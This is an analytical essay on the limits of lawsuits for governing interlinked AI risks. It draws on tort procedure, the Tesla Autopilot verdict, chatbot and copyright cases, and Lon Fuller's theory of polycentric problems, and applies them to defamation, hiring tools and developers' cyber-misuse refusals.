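# The limits of case-by-case litigation as a way to govern interlinked AI risks

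## How a lawsuit governs conduct, and what makes AI risks interlinked

In a civil lawsuit, one party, the plaintiff, takes another, the defendant, to court to get money, an order or a ruling on their rights. Many civil suits, such as those over an unpaid bill or a broken lease, matter only to the parties. But lawsuits also govern dangerous businesses, because a company that expects to pay for the injuries it causes has a reason to prevent them. In the United States, where Congress has so far created no dedicated regulator for artificial intelligence, people increasingly use lawsuits this way against the companies that make it. *Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of cases against social media and chatbot companies in the hundreds. Several of its contributors work for Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs in chatbot cases, so they are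 not neutral about whether this use of lawsuits is a good thing.

### From injury to judgment

Suits over injuries mostly fall under tort law, which lets people sue over civil wrongs other than breaches of contract. Judges made most of it, one decision at a time, and each state has its own version. The most common tort is negligence, which means harming someone by failing to take reasonable care. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), the plaintiff ordinarily has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty, that the defendant breached it, that they suffered an injury the law recognises, and that the breach caused the injury. To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between the two is direct enough for a court to think it fair to hold the defendant responsible. The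 second requirement typically depends on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm.

Under strict liability, whoever caused the harm pays, however careful they were. Courts apply it to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and in a modified form to products. A person injured by a defective product generally needs to show only that a commercial seller sold it, that it was already defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury. In practice, though, product liability mixes strict rules with negligence-like ones, in proportions that vary by state, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. They add that courts had by then mostly declined to treat software as a product unless it came inside a physical one.

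A lawsuit over a car crash shows the stages of a suit in order, because it went further than nearly all suits do. On 25 April 2019, in Key Largo, Florida, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026).

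A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means a real connection to the matter and a harm from it, so nobody can sue there over a risk that has not hurt anyone and is not about to. The plaintiff then files a complaint that describes the injury, explains how the defendant caused it and asks for a remedy. The defendant can answer the complaint or first file a motion to dismiss, arguing, for instance, that the court has no authority over the dispute or that the law offers no remedy even if everything in the complaint is true.

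Technology companies won at this stage for years. Social media platforms relied on the First Amendment and on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for what their users post. Chapman and colleagues find that judges now allow more of these claims to proceed. In what they describe as the first case against an AI chatbot company, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that Megan Garcia could proceed with her suit against Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son.

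The next stage is discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and let the other side question witnesses under oath. This can reveal what a company's staff knew about a danger but would never have volunteered. Outsiders may not learn of it, though. According to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's public website, journalists have no right to attend discovery sessions, and evidence exchanged in discovery is not part of the trial record. After discovery, either side may ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on the ground that no facts remain for a trial to settle and the law clearly favours its case.

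Otherwise the parties negotiate or go to trial. The vast majority of civil cases end before trial, many in settlements whose terms stay private. Garcia's case ended in a settlement with Character.AI and Google. McGee, the driver in the Florida crash case, also settled. Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026), and went to a jury trial.

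A federal civil jury has six to twelve members, who must be unanimous unless the parties accept less. The plaintiff has to convince them only that the claim is more likely true than not, a much lower bar than for a criminal conviction. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. CBT News' *Judge rejects Tesla's Autopilot fatality case* lists $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides' estate, $23.1 million to Angulo, and $200 million to punish the company, about $243 million in all. Tesla asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to set the verdict aside, arguing that McGee alone was at fault and that the car was not defective. She refused in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July 2026, more than seven years after the crash, the appeal was still pending.

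Most damages are compensatory. They aim to put the plaintiff back where they stood before the injury, and cover hospital bills, lost wages and harms that are harder to value in money, such as pain. Courts can add punitive damages, like Tesla's $200 million, when the defendant behaved egregiously, though statutes and the Constitution can both limit them. Instead of damages, or along with them, a court can issue an injunction, which orders someone to do something or stop doing it. In an emergency, a judge can grant a restraining order for up to 14 days without notifying the other side. A preliminary injunction can last until the trial, and a permanent one may follow if the plaintiff wins. Injunctions govern a technology more directly than damages, which leave the company to decide what, if anything, to change.

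Individuals, businesses, organisations and governments can all sue. State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of their states, are particularly important because they act for the public. New Mexico's attorney general won a jury verdict requiring Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers and endangering children, and several others have sued chatbot companies or opened investigations into them.

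### How a judgment reaches people outside the case

Strictly speaking, a judgment binds only the parties, but it also guides other people, partly through precedent. When an appeals court decides a point of law, the courts below it must follow that ruling in later cases, and lawyers advise their clients accordingly. A jury's verdict makes no precedent by itself, so the Tesla appeal poses a greater legal risk to other carmakers than the trial did. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that had no part in the crash, joined a brief urging the appeals court not to create a duty to fit cars with non-standard features, according to its *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

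However, a California ruling on negligence law does not set binding precedent in Texas or any other state. Van der Merwe and colleagues think states could well disagree about when a developer is liable for someone else's misuse of its model, as they have disagreed about gunmakers' liability for mass shootings. Settlements set no precedent in any state.

Fear of similar suits affects companies' conduct sooner. Electrek reported dozens of comparable cases against Tesla, and the plaintiffs now know how much one jury awarded. In California, a jury awarded $6 million to a plaintiff who blamed Meta and Google for a social media addiction. Snap and TikTok had settled similar claims before trial.

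Insurance affects even firms that don't keep track of court rulings. An insurer that has paid for other firms' accidents can raise a company's liability premium, require precautions or refuse cover. Judges made sellers strictly liable for defects partly because they reasoned that a business can usually bear or insure against a loss more easily than the injured person.

### What an agency does

An agency is a government body that a legislature creates and puts in charge of a field, as Congress put the Food and Drug Administration in charge of medicines. Much of its work happens before anyone is hurt. It writes rules that bind every firm in the field, and it may require firms to get a licence before they build or sell something. It also inspects firms, and it fines those that break the rules or takes them to court. Lawyers call this ex ante control, while a lawsuit is ex post control because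 it follows the harm. For frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, van der Merwe and colleagues describe officials who would set safety standards, monitor companies' compliance and perhaps license the systems most likely to endanger national security.

Regulation and tort liability reinforce each other. Courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as powerful evidence of negligence, so a rule that an agency cannot easily enforce may still lead to large damages against a company once somebody is injured. Unlike a plaintiff, an agency needs a statute that gives it power, staff who understand the technology, and independence from the firms it oversees. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort if they had to pick one, but they cite the danger of industry influence as one reason to keep both.

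### Three features of an interlinked risk

The Florida crash suited a courtroom fairly well because it was a single collision with two victims, and a jury could divide the fault between a driver and a manufacturer. Many AI risks are not like that. A risk is interlinked if its causes lie with several actors, or if remedying it in one place changes the risk elsewhere. Interlinked risks have up to three features.

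**Several actors contribute to one harm.** In November 2025, researchers at PIRG, a consumer group, reported that in their tests an AI teddy bear called Kumma had explained how to find and light matches and had talked in depth about sex. FoloToy, a Singapore firm, made the bear using OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI suspended the firm for violating OpenAI's policies (OPB, *Consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys*, 2025). If a child had started a fire, a jury would have had to divide the fault among a toymaker, a model developer and perhaps the parents. Still more firms may be involved if they retrain a developer's model or pass along its output before it reaches the user.

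**A fix at one company can move the risk to another.** Character.AI barred under-18s from talking to its chatbots after several lawsuits. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) then found Reddit threads full of teenagers pleading for alternatives, and small developers eager to supply them. Dennis Colley, who runs the site HereHaven, said its core users are "16 to 25, give or take". He said of the people leaving Character.AI, "I'm totally trying to capitalise on it." Another site, OpenCharacter, let users plug in models without safety guardrails, and its founder says it has 100,000 users.

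It is hard to say how much risk moved. The reporting rests largely on what developers told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and includes no count of the teenagers who switched. Character.AI has millions of users, while Seewa AI, one of the newcomers, had fewer than 400 and took in about $100 a month. Total harm may well have fallen, but by less than the change at Character.AI alone would suggest, and any risk that moved went to tiny firms with weak age checks.

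Something similar happened with the bear. Malay Mail (2025) reported that Kumma was on sale again for $99 within about two weeks of the suspension and that, according to FoloToy's website, it now ran on a chatbot from a platform owned by the Chinese firm ByteDance. FoloToy had announced a safety audit, so the new version may be better, but OpenAI's decision could not ensure that.

**A remedy can affect people who are not parties to the lawsuit.** The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, both in training its models and in ChatGPT's output. They wanted ChatGPT's past answers as evidence, but OpenAI was deleting some of them, partly at users' request. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered the company to keep everything it would otherwise have deleted. According to OpenAI's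 *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered users of its Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans but not its Enterprise and Edu plans.

None of these people was a party to the case. One user, Aidan Hunt, asked to join it to defend the privacy of those chats, and Wang refused. Some of her reasons were procedural, since Hunt had filed late and his two-page request lacked the required pleading. But she also held that users' privacy was a "collateral" issue in a copyright suit, and that outsiders may join only if they have an interest in the existing dispute.

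This was an order about evidence, not a final remedy, and the court did consider the users. Wang had asked OpenAI months earlier whether it could separate or anonymise the chats, and she stressed that her order did not hand them to the publishers. OpenAI also argued the users' side, partly for its own reasons. In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), the parties later agreed to end the duty to keep new chats as of 26 September. When Wang afterwards ordered OpenAI to turn over a sample of 20 million chats without identifying details, the district judge upheld her, finding that she had weighed users' privacy adequately, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. A judge can therefore take absent people into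 account, but they still have no lawyer of their own in court, and as non-parties they cannot file the formal objection by which a party asks the district judge to review a magistrate judge's order.

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller called a question polycentric when each possible answer changes the right answer to many others. Interlinked risks often raise such questions. Courts address them one dispute at a time, though each case can leave a precedent, a price or a warning for the next. Can a series of separate cases handle shared causes, risks shifted elsewhere and effects on people who are not in court, or only some of these?

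## Polycentric problems: why some questions do not fit a courtroom

Fuller developed this idea in an essay on which tasks courts are fit to handle. He taught jurisprudence at Harvard Law School and gave a draft to a discussion group there in 1957. He revised it in 1959 and 1961 and meant to expand it into a book, but he never published the whole of it himself. The full essay appeared after his death as *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978). Specialists already knew it well because he had circulated copies widely. John Allison, in *Fuller's Analysis of Polycentric Disputes and the Limits of Adjudication* (1994), describes it as influential in both England and North America.

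### What the parties do in court

Fuller's essay starts from how people take part in decisions that affect them. Voters take part by voting, and the parties to a contract by bargaining and agreeing. In adjudication, people take part by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments to someone who has a duty to consider them. Baseball umpires and livestock judges have to be impartial, but they don't adjudicate in Fuller's sense, because they don't have to hear evidence and argument before deciding. A politician can put a reasoned case to voters, but voters have no duty to listen, as a judge has when a lawyer argues a case.

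The judge must also decide rationally. A farmer with too many potatoes who swaps some for onions does not have to defend the trade on general grounds, because it is enough that the trade suits both sides. But if a judge could decide without reasons, the parties' arguments would be pointless. Courts must therefore meet a standard of rationality that markets and elections do not. Fuller's test of whether a task suits a court is thus whether the people affected can still take part meaningfully, through proofs and arguments, once a judge has the task.

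A difficult case can pass this test. *Polycentricity* (Theil, 2015) points out that Fuller was not talking about facts that are hard to establish. A trial over a chemical patent may depend on evidence that few people understand and still suit a court, as long as each side knows what it has to prove.

### Paintings, prices and football players

Timken, a rich woman who died in New York, left her varied collection of pictures to two museums, the Metropolitan and the National Gallery, "in equal shares", but did not specify which pictures each should get. When the judge remarked that the museums seemed to have a real problem, a lawyer for one replied that they were good friends and would work it out. Fuller considers what would have happened if they had argued over the division in court instead. If the Gallery gets the Renoir, it may want the Cézanne less and the Bellows more. So its lawyers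 can't say how much it needs the Cézanne until they know where the Renoir is going, and the same is true of every other picture.

Because a painting's value to a museum depends on which others the museum gets, the judge has to compare whole divisions of the collection instead of taking the paintings one by one. Even ten paintings can be divided between two museums in 1,024 ways. Fuller expected a judge in this position to start mediating, or to let one museum make two piles and the other choose. Either might work well, but neither decides the case on the museums' proofs and arguments.

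He called such tasks polycentric, or many-centred, and credited the concept to *The Logic of Liberty* (1951) by Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to social theory. As Club Troppo's *Markets as 'causal spread'* (2020) explains, Polanyi pictured a frame of straight rods, joined at their ends, with a nail holding up the top and a weight hanging below. Calculating its new shape means working out how each rod strains every other, directly and through the rods between. Yet the frame settles by itself, as each rod adjusts to the stress. Polanyi wanted to explain how markets and science could work without a central planner. He also described how to solve many such problems approximately, by dealing with one centre at a time and treating the rest as fixed.

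Fuller compares a polycentric problem to a spider web. A pull on one strand spreads tension through the whole web in a complicated pattern. Doubling the pull will probably change the pattern rather than just double the tension everywhere, especially if a weak strand snaps. Each crossing of strands is a centre from which tension spreads.

To show why polycentric problems do not suit lawsuits, Fuller imagined a socialist state in which courts set all wages and prices. Courts would be too slow, but he thought that was the lesser problem. A rise in the price of aluminium may change the demand for thirty kinds of steel, twenty kinds of plastic and many woods and other metals, and each of those changes has effects of its own. The court could not list everyone with a stake in the outcome until it had chosen a price, because a rise of three cents a pound would affect different people from a rise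 of five cents. Each possible award might require "a redefinition" of the parties.

The number of people is therefore a secondary matter. Assigning the eleven players of a football team to their positions is polycentric, because putting Jones in at quarterback affects the others differently from putting him in at left end. The Timken bequest was also polycentric, though it had only two claimants, each with a lawyer. But if a railway overcharges ten thousand passengers by a dollar each, a court can order refunds without this difficulty, because one passenger's refund doesn't affect what the railway owes the next. Later accounts often blur this point. *Polycentricity* (Aligica and Tarko, 2012), for example, summarises Fuller as holding that judges are more likely to err when an issue affects many parties. He did think numbers mattered, but he called the shifting set of affected people the more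 fundamental problem.

### A matter of degree

Fuller's last example looks like an ordinary negligence case. Somebody sues a railway, and the court holds that the company was negligent because it had not built an underpass at a particular crossing. Nothing may distinguish this crossing from the others on the line, so the railway now has reason to build underpasses at all of them. But blasting also kills people, and building along the whole line might cause more deaths than relying on the familiar warning signs. If so, in trying to settle the rights of two parties, the court gave a bad answer to a question about the entire line, parts of which nobody could bring before it in a suit over one injury.

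Fuller did not conclude that courts should stay out of railway accident cases. He thought almost every case had some hidden polycentric elements, and that the task was to recognise when they had become "so significant and predominant" that a court had reached its limits. He offered no way to measure this, which is a weakness because two judges who accept his whole argument may still disagree about whether a particular case has passed that point.

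He also thought courts could absorb many of these elements over time if they read precedents flexibly. Suppose a second person sues over another crossing, and this time the railway presents figures on deaths from blasting. A court willing to reformulate the first ruling can use the figures to narrow the rule. The proper limits of adjudication are tighter for a court that applies the first ruling to the letter, because it cannot make that change. Fuller described the flexible approach as a collaboration between courts, "projected through time".

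This comes close to Polanyi's method of treating one centre at a time. According to Jacobs, in *Michael Polanyi and Spontaneous Order, 1941-1951*, Polanyi saw the common law as an order that arises without a planner, as each judge adjusts to earlier decisions. Fuller thus borrowed the concept of polycentricity from someone who thought judge-made law handled such problems rather well. The two men don't really contradict each other, since Polanyi was describing generations of judges and Fuller mostly one judge with one case. But an engineer can go back to every joint of the frame until the numbers converge, whereas courts return to a question only when somebody sues and refuses to settle. Corrections may therefore come late, or may never reach the parts of the problem that produce no plaintiffs.

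According to Theil's summary of Fuller, judges who decide polycentric problems anyway cause results they did not intend, involve people whom nobody represents in the case, make assumptions about the facts, and recast the problem in a form that courts are used to. The decision may then prove unworkable. Mbazira, citing Fuller's essay in *Confronting the problem of polycentricity in enforcing the socio-economic rights*, adds that people ignore such a decision, or the court withdraws or modifies it, sometimes repeatedly.

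### Damages, designs and orders

Some questions in a tort case can be much more polycentric than others. James Henderson, a law professor at Cornell, broadly accepts Fuller's limits and thinks tort law has mostly stayed within them. In *The Constitutive Dimensions of Tort* (2013), he contrasts polycentric questions with "unicentric" ones, where the dispute is over more or less of a single thing. The amount of compensation is a unicentric question. The parties may argue over many items, such as wages and medical bills, but settling one doesn't reopen the others, and each dispute is only about whether the total should be higher or lower.

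Car design is polycentric. The engine affects the choice of transmission, both affect the suspension, and all three affect the weight of the car, which affects how much fuel it uses. A jury asked only whether a design is reasonable still faces this difficulty if it has to rethink the whole car to answer.

In practice, courts seldom have to design a car themselves. The plaintiff has to name a precaution that the manufacturer failed to take, and the manufacturer defends the car as it is. The court then chooses between these two designs, which is much easier than working out a third. Henderson says that courts here implement solutions more than they solve problems. This seems to meet Fuller's test, since both sides have something definite to prove. But the winning precaution may not make the car safer overall, because the jury considers only the change that the plaintiff's lawyers chose to argue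 about.

Orders to change a company's conduct are harder for courts to handle than damages. Henderson's example is an order that a complex business reorganise its operations to pollute the air less, which puts the court in the position of a designer. This matters for interlinked risks generally, because such orders govern a company's conduct most directly and are also the remedy most likely to raise polycentric questions.

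### Managers and bargains

Fuller thought only managerial direction and contract were suited to solving strongly polycentric problems. A football coach can try Jones at quarterback, watch what happens to the rest of the team, and move him the following week without giving anyone a hearing. Two museums can trade pictures until neither wants another swap. No one in either case has to justify the result by general principles or work out in advance who might object. According to Theil, Fuller also considered legislatures suited to such problems, because their members reach decisions through negotiation and deals.

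Whether Fuller's limit applies to a government agency depends on the procedure it uses. Fuller counted administrative tribunals and arbitration boards as adjudicators along with courts. An official who must base a decision on evidence from a formal hearing therefore faces the same limit as a judge, while an official who writes a rule and amends it after a year works more like the coach.

Fuller also left room for what he called a mixture of adjudication and negotiation. Mbazira describes his proposal for a dispute over a wage agreement with many variables. The employer and the union each pick an arbitrator, and the two sit with a neutral chair. The partisan arbitrators know how each possible award would affect their own side, and they can explain this to the chair while the three look for terms they can all accept. This works only if every party that matters is represented, which is easier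 to arrange in one factory than across an economy.

### Objections, and what Fuller could reply

Allison's main criticism is that polycentric disputes are more common than Fuller and his followers recognised, at least in cases about government administration. Jeff King, who writes on social rights such as housing and health care, thinks they are common everywhere. In a passage that Aligica and Tarko quote, he points out that a product liability judgment can bankrupt a company and upset a large network of contracts, and that a dispute over a city's water contract may affect millions of people. Nobody concludes that courts should turn such cases away, so King treats polycentricity as a reason for care. In *Judging Social Rights* (2012), he makes it one of four principles of judicial restraint, with others such as democratic legitimacy and expertise.

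Fuller could reply that he had already found polycentric elements in almost everything courts do, and that wide effects are not enough to make a question polycentric. When a company goes bankrupt after losing a lawsuit, its suppliers suffer, but whether it owed the plaintiff money did not depend on them. In the Timken case, by contrast, the right place for one painting depended on where the others went. Several of King's examples resemble the bankruptcy, and those examples do not count against Fuller's central claim.

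Cases about public budgets are a more serious challenge. South Africa, whose constitution includes rights to housing and health care, has some clear examples. Mbazira recounts that Mr Soobramoney, who had chronic kidney failure, asked the Constitutional Court to order a state hospital to give him dialysis, at an estimated cost of about 60,000 rand a year per patient. The court refused because the hospital would then have to treat everyone in his position, which would make substantial inroads into the health budget, strain machines that were already wearing out, and require more staff or more overtime. The judges recognised that the problem was polycentric, but they still heard the case and decided it.

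In the *Grootboom* case on housing, the same court would not define a minimum that every person could claim, because people's needs varied too much and it lacked the information. But it ruled that the government's housing programme was unreasonable because it made no provision for people in desperate need. The government then adopted an emergency housing policy, in which it acknowledged that the ruling was the cause. The judges asked whether the programme excluded an obvious group, a question the parties could argue about, and left the design to officials. This suggests that a court can often help with a polycentric problem by choosing which part of it to answer. Mbazira borrows a comparison from the legal scholar Richard Epstein, that an auditor who can't correct every abuse in a department's purchasing should still challenge a $5,000 coffee pot.

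Kent Roach reads Fuller similarly. *Polycentricity and Queue Jumping in Public Law Remedies* (2016) argues that most commentators portray Fuller as more hostile to complex remedies than he was. Roach interprets him as allowing courts to deal cautiously with polycentric issues if they rely on negotiation between the parties and on the expertise of legislatures and governments. Roach would have courts give the successful litigant a tangible remedy wherever possible and use more tentative remedies for the wider problem. He also thinks many later writers were unwise to dismiss Fuller's concern for the integrity of adjudication, and that courts can lose their focus when they take on too many polycentric problems.

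Abram Chayes and Owen Fiss, who wrote about lawsuits to reform public institutions, found Fuller's picture of a judge between two opponents too narrow, since a judge can bring in other affected groups. Fuller might answer that a judge who gets a dozen groups to bargain is using what he called a mixed form, but he would still need to explain why that is bad if it works.

Another objection is that other institutions face polycentric problems too. Theil argues that voters, managers and lawmakers also cause effects they did not intend and make decisions for people who had no say. Minorities may do worse in a legislature than in a courtroom. When the US Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the legislatures of segregated states could hardly claim to represent Black citizens, because officials there were obstructing their right to vote. Mbazira adds that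 lawmakers usually write statutes in the abstract, while courts see problems that nobody anticipated.

*Brown* doesn't refute Fuller as completely as Theil suggests. Whether a state may segregate its schools by race is a question of principle that two sides can argue. The polycentric question of how each district should reorganise its schools came afterwards. But the general objection holds. Fuller's argument is about what the parties to a lawsuit lose when a judge takes on a polycentric task. A coach who moves players around breaks no promise to hear them, but may still pick a bad team. Showing that a legislature or an agency would decide better than a court requires evidence of how these institutions perform, which Fuller's theory does not supply.

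### A different idea: polycentric governance

The political scientist Vincent Ostrom also took up Polanyi's term, but used it differently, to describe a kind of political system. In the 1960s, reformers complained that American metropolitan areas had too many cities, counties and special districts getting in one another's way, and wanted to merge these governments. Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren suggested in 1961 that the apparent chaos might have an underlying order. Ostrom (1972), in *Polycentricity*, defines a polycentric political system as one in which many officials and bodies have limited and fairly independent powers to make, enforce and change legal relationships, and no single one has the final say over the use of force.

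Fuller's polycentric problem is a kind of question, while polycentric governance is a way of dividing authority. One judge may be unable to handle a polycentric problem that several courts, attorneys general and agencies can manage tolerably well, each dealing with a piece of it and adjusting to the others. Ostrom followed Polanyi in treating the judiciary as a polycentric order, in which independent judges and lawyers work under common rules. He also rejected the presumption that overlapping authority is wasteful. The FBI, for example, does not necessarily duplicate the work of state and local police.

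His wife and collaborator Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, helped to test the idea on police forces. According to Aligica and Tarko, the team first compared small independent departments around Indianapolis with the big city force, which served very similar neighbourhoods next door. They extended the study to Chicago and St. Louis, repeated it in Grand Rapids and Nashville, and checked the results against a survey of citizens in 109 cities. Places with a mix of small, medium and large departments generally did better than places with only one or two large ones. This is good evidence against merging police forces for the sake of it, though policing is a service that each department delivers mainly on its own territory.

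In Ostrom's account, a polycentric system works well only if its governing bodies match the scale of the effects they deal with, have ways to cooperate on joint tasks, and have somewhere to take their conflicts, which will often be a court. Matching the scale is particularly hard when a danger can move. A police department can drive burglars out of its own district, but it has no authority in the district where they turn up next.

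## How the polycentric test applies to AI harms

Fuller left no scale for measuring how polycentric a question is, so ranking AI disputes takes judgement. One workable guide is how much the right answer between the two parties depends on what people outside the case do. By that guide, a false statement about one person is the least polycentric of the common disputes, followed by a user's death after conversations with a chatbot, bias in a hiring tool, training on copyrighted work, safeguards against misuse at several developers, and competitive racing, which is the most polycentric. The order is rough, because a case becomes more polycentric when the plaintiff wants a redesign as well as money.

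### False statements and deaths

Robby Starbuck is suing Google over false statements that he says its Bard, Gemini and Gemma models produced about him. Google tried to end the case, but in July 2026 a Delaware judge let it proceed to discovery (Wulfsohn 2026, *Conservative activist Robby Starbuck notches major legal win against Google*). Whether the statements are false and whether Google was at fault don't depend on what other companies do, and paying Starbuck would not change what Google owes anyone else.

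Fault may be hard to prove, but each side knows what it has to show. A well-known plaintiff usually has to show "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, discusses Starbuck's unusual theory for proving actual malice, which treats a chatbot's output as evidence against its maker.

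In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Gregory Dickinson argues that defamation law already covers chatbots because it has never required a human author. A Georgia court, for example, allowed a libel claim over a phone book that printed a repair shop's slogan as "Get it in rear" instead of "Get it in gear". In his account, a developer is liable if it learned of a false statement and kept publishing it, or if a better design was available. A court can decide whether a developer ignored a warning by looking at that developer alone, but whether a better design was available is a wider question, since a model that makes fewer false statements may also refuse more legitimate questions about other people.

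The remedy can be narrow too. According to Moody (2026), a Munich court temporarily barred Google from spreading false claims about two local publishers through AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. The summaries had confused the publishers with other companies and linked them to scams. The order concerned only Google and the two publishers, and it left Google to work out how to comply. American judges rarely grant such an order before trial, because the First Amendment makes them wary of restraining speech.

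A lawsuit over a death after chatbot conversations, such as Megan Garcia's over her son, is more polycentric because the jury has to judge a safeguard that would apply to every user, though it hears mostly about the person who died. A chatbot that ended the conversation whenever someone mentioned suicide might prevent one death but cut off another person who had nobody else to talk to. Some users would go elsewhere, as teenagers did when Character.AI shut them out.

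These effects rarely make the case too complex to decide, because the jury compares only two designs, as in Henderson's car cases, and can award money without ordering a redesign. Dickinson admits that negligence law is under strain when nobody can tell whether a coding choice, the training data or several subsystems together caused an injury. But that is a problem of proof and would exist even if the product had only one user.

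### Hiring tools and training data

*Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026) reviews 559 federal court opinions involving AI, including two age discrimination suits that pose very different questions. In one, a plaintiff alleged that a housing company had used Facebook's ad targeting to show its adverts only to people aged 50 or under. Two sides can easily argue about a flat age limit. In the other, *Mobley v. Workday*, the plaintiff alleged that Workday's hiring system, which several employers used, was biased against applicants over 40. If a tool scores people on many things, the parties have to argue from statistics about who gets through, and the usual measures of fairness conflict with one another.

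Suppose 100 younger and 100 older people apply for a job that requires a certificate, which 50 of the younger applicants and 20 of the older ones hold. A hiring tool recommends 50 younger applicants, 40 of them qualified, and 20 older ones, 16 of them qualified. In both groups, the tool recommends 80% of the qualified applicants, and 80% of those it recommends are qualified. It is fair by both measures, but it recommends half of the younger applicants and only a fifth of the older ones. If a court required the tool to recommend 35 from each group, at least 15 of the recommended older applicants would be unqualified, and at least 15 qualified younger applicants would miss out.

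Engineering cannot remove the conflict. In any group, the share of people who are qualified equals the share the tool recommends, times the share of recommended people who are qualified, divided by the share of qualified people who are recommended. For the older group that is 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 0.8, or 0.2. If the two groups had the same three figures, they would also have the same share of qualified people, and here they don't.

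A judge who chooses one measure of fairness for a hiring tool also chooses which applicants will have a grievance under the other measures. Jobs are limited, so moving one person up the list moves someone else down. This is a polycentric problem in Fuller's sense, but a legislature can remove much of it by specifying the measure in a statute. The parties can then argue about whether the tool meets that measure.

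Copyright suits over training data affect more people. Yu and Hutson found 29 opinions in suits against the owner of an AI system over the use of the plaintiffs' work to train it, including suits by authors against Meta and by music publishers against Anthropic. Whether Meta copied a particular novel is a fairly simple question. Fair use, the usual defence, is harder to judge because it depends partly on whether the copying harms the market for the work, including the market for training licences. Developers have little reason to buy licences unless judges require them, so the size of the harm depends partly on the ruling.

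If judges require licences and set the price, they set it for the work of many people who are not in court. As in Fuller's aluminium problem, the price has wider effects. A developer might license every book it could find at a dollar each but only bestsellers at a thousand dollars, and the authors it left out would have been better off with the lower price. Judges can avoid most of this by deciding only whether a developer needs permission and leaving the price to bargaining, which Fuller thought well suited to such problems, though the ruling still changes what each side can demand.

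### Two developers and one safeguard

Developers train their models to refuse requests that could help someone break into a computer. Strict refusals also hinder defenders, who attack their own systems to find weaknesses. A plaintiff might ask a court to make developer A tighten its refusals while developer B sells a similar model.

| Who tightens | Misuses blocked | Misuses that move elsewhere | Misuses prevented | Defensive tasks stopped | Net result |
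|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 40 | 30 | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| B alone | 20 | 15 | 5 | 15 | −10 |
| Both | 60 | 15 | 45 | 30 | +15 |

If a judge orders only developer A to tighten its restrictions, A blocks 40 misuses, but 30 of them go ahead on another model. The order therefore prevents 10 misuses, and it stops 15 legitimate defensive tasks. If a defensive task counts as much as a misuse, the judge is right to refuse the order. A judge hearing a separate case against developer B is also right to refuse, by a wider margin. But if both developers tightened their restrictions, attackers would have fewer alternatives, and the misuses prevented would outnumber the defensive tasks stopped by 15. Separate cases miss this better outcome even when each judge decides correctly.

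A patient judge might get both A and B to tighten in two steps. Once A has tightened, tightening at B prevents another 35 misuses but loses 15 defensive tasks, a net gain of 20. So a judge who knew that a successful case against B would follow should make the order against A, even though it does harm at first. This is close to the collaboration between courts over time that Fuller hoped for. However, the judge cannot be sure that anyone will sue B, or that another judge would decide that case the same way.

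The result depends most on where blocked attackers go. The example assumes that most of those who leave A or B would use the other one, so only 15 find another route when both tighten. If more than 30 did, the joint order would also do more harm than good. The example also assumes that attackers who move do as much damage with the new model. If the new model were weaker and they did only half the damage, the order against A alone would have a net benefit of 10, and the judge should grant it.

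The example also assumes that defenders are less able to switch providers than attackers, perhaps because their employers approve only certain suppliers. If six of A's 15 blocked defenders took their work to B, the order against A would be worth making. The result also depends on giving a stopped defensive task the same weight as a misuse. If a stopped task counts for less than two-thirds of a misuse, the judge should order A to tighten its refusals without waiting for B. If it counts for more than one and a half misuses, even the joint order is wrong.

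Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports a British official's warning that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. This could be a reason to give less weight to the harm that model refusals do to defenders, since defenders who get less out of AI lose less when a model refuses them, or to give it more weight, since they are already behind.

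There is some evidence on where attackers go. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who illegally resell access to commercial models. Resold access still runs through the original developer's model, so a court order that tightened refusals there would affect it. But anyone can download an open model, run it privately and retrain it to stop refusing, and no order against A or B would change that.

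The report gives no figures for how many attackers use each route, so we can't tell whether the 15 in the example is realistic. But it suggests that a court could bind every large commercial developer and still leave attackers another route. Those who took it might lose little capability. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute found that the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable on cyber tasks to Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months earlier. In 2025 the institute had estimated the gap at six to ten months. It warned that open models might not match the jumps that newer closed models had since made.

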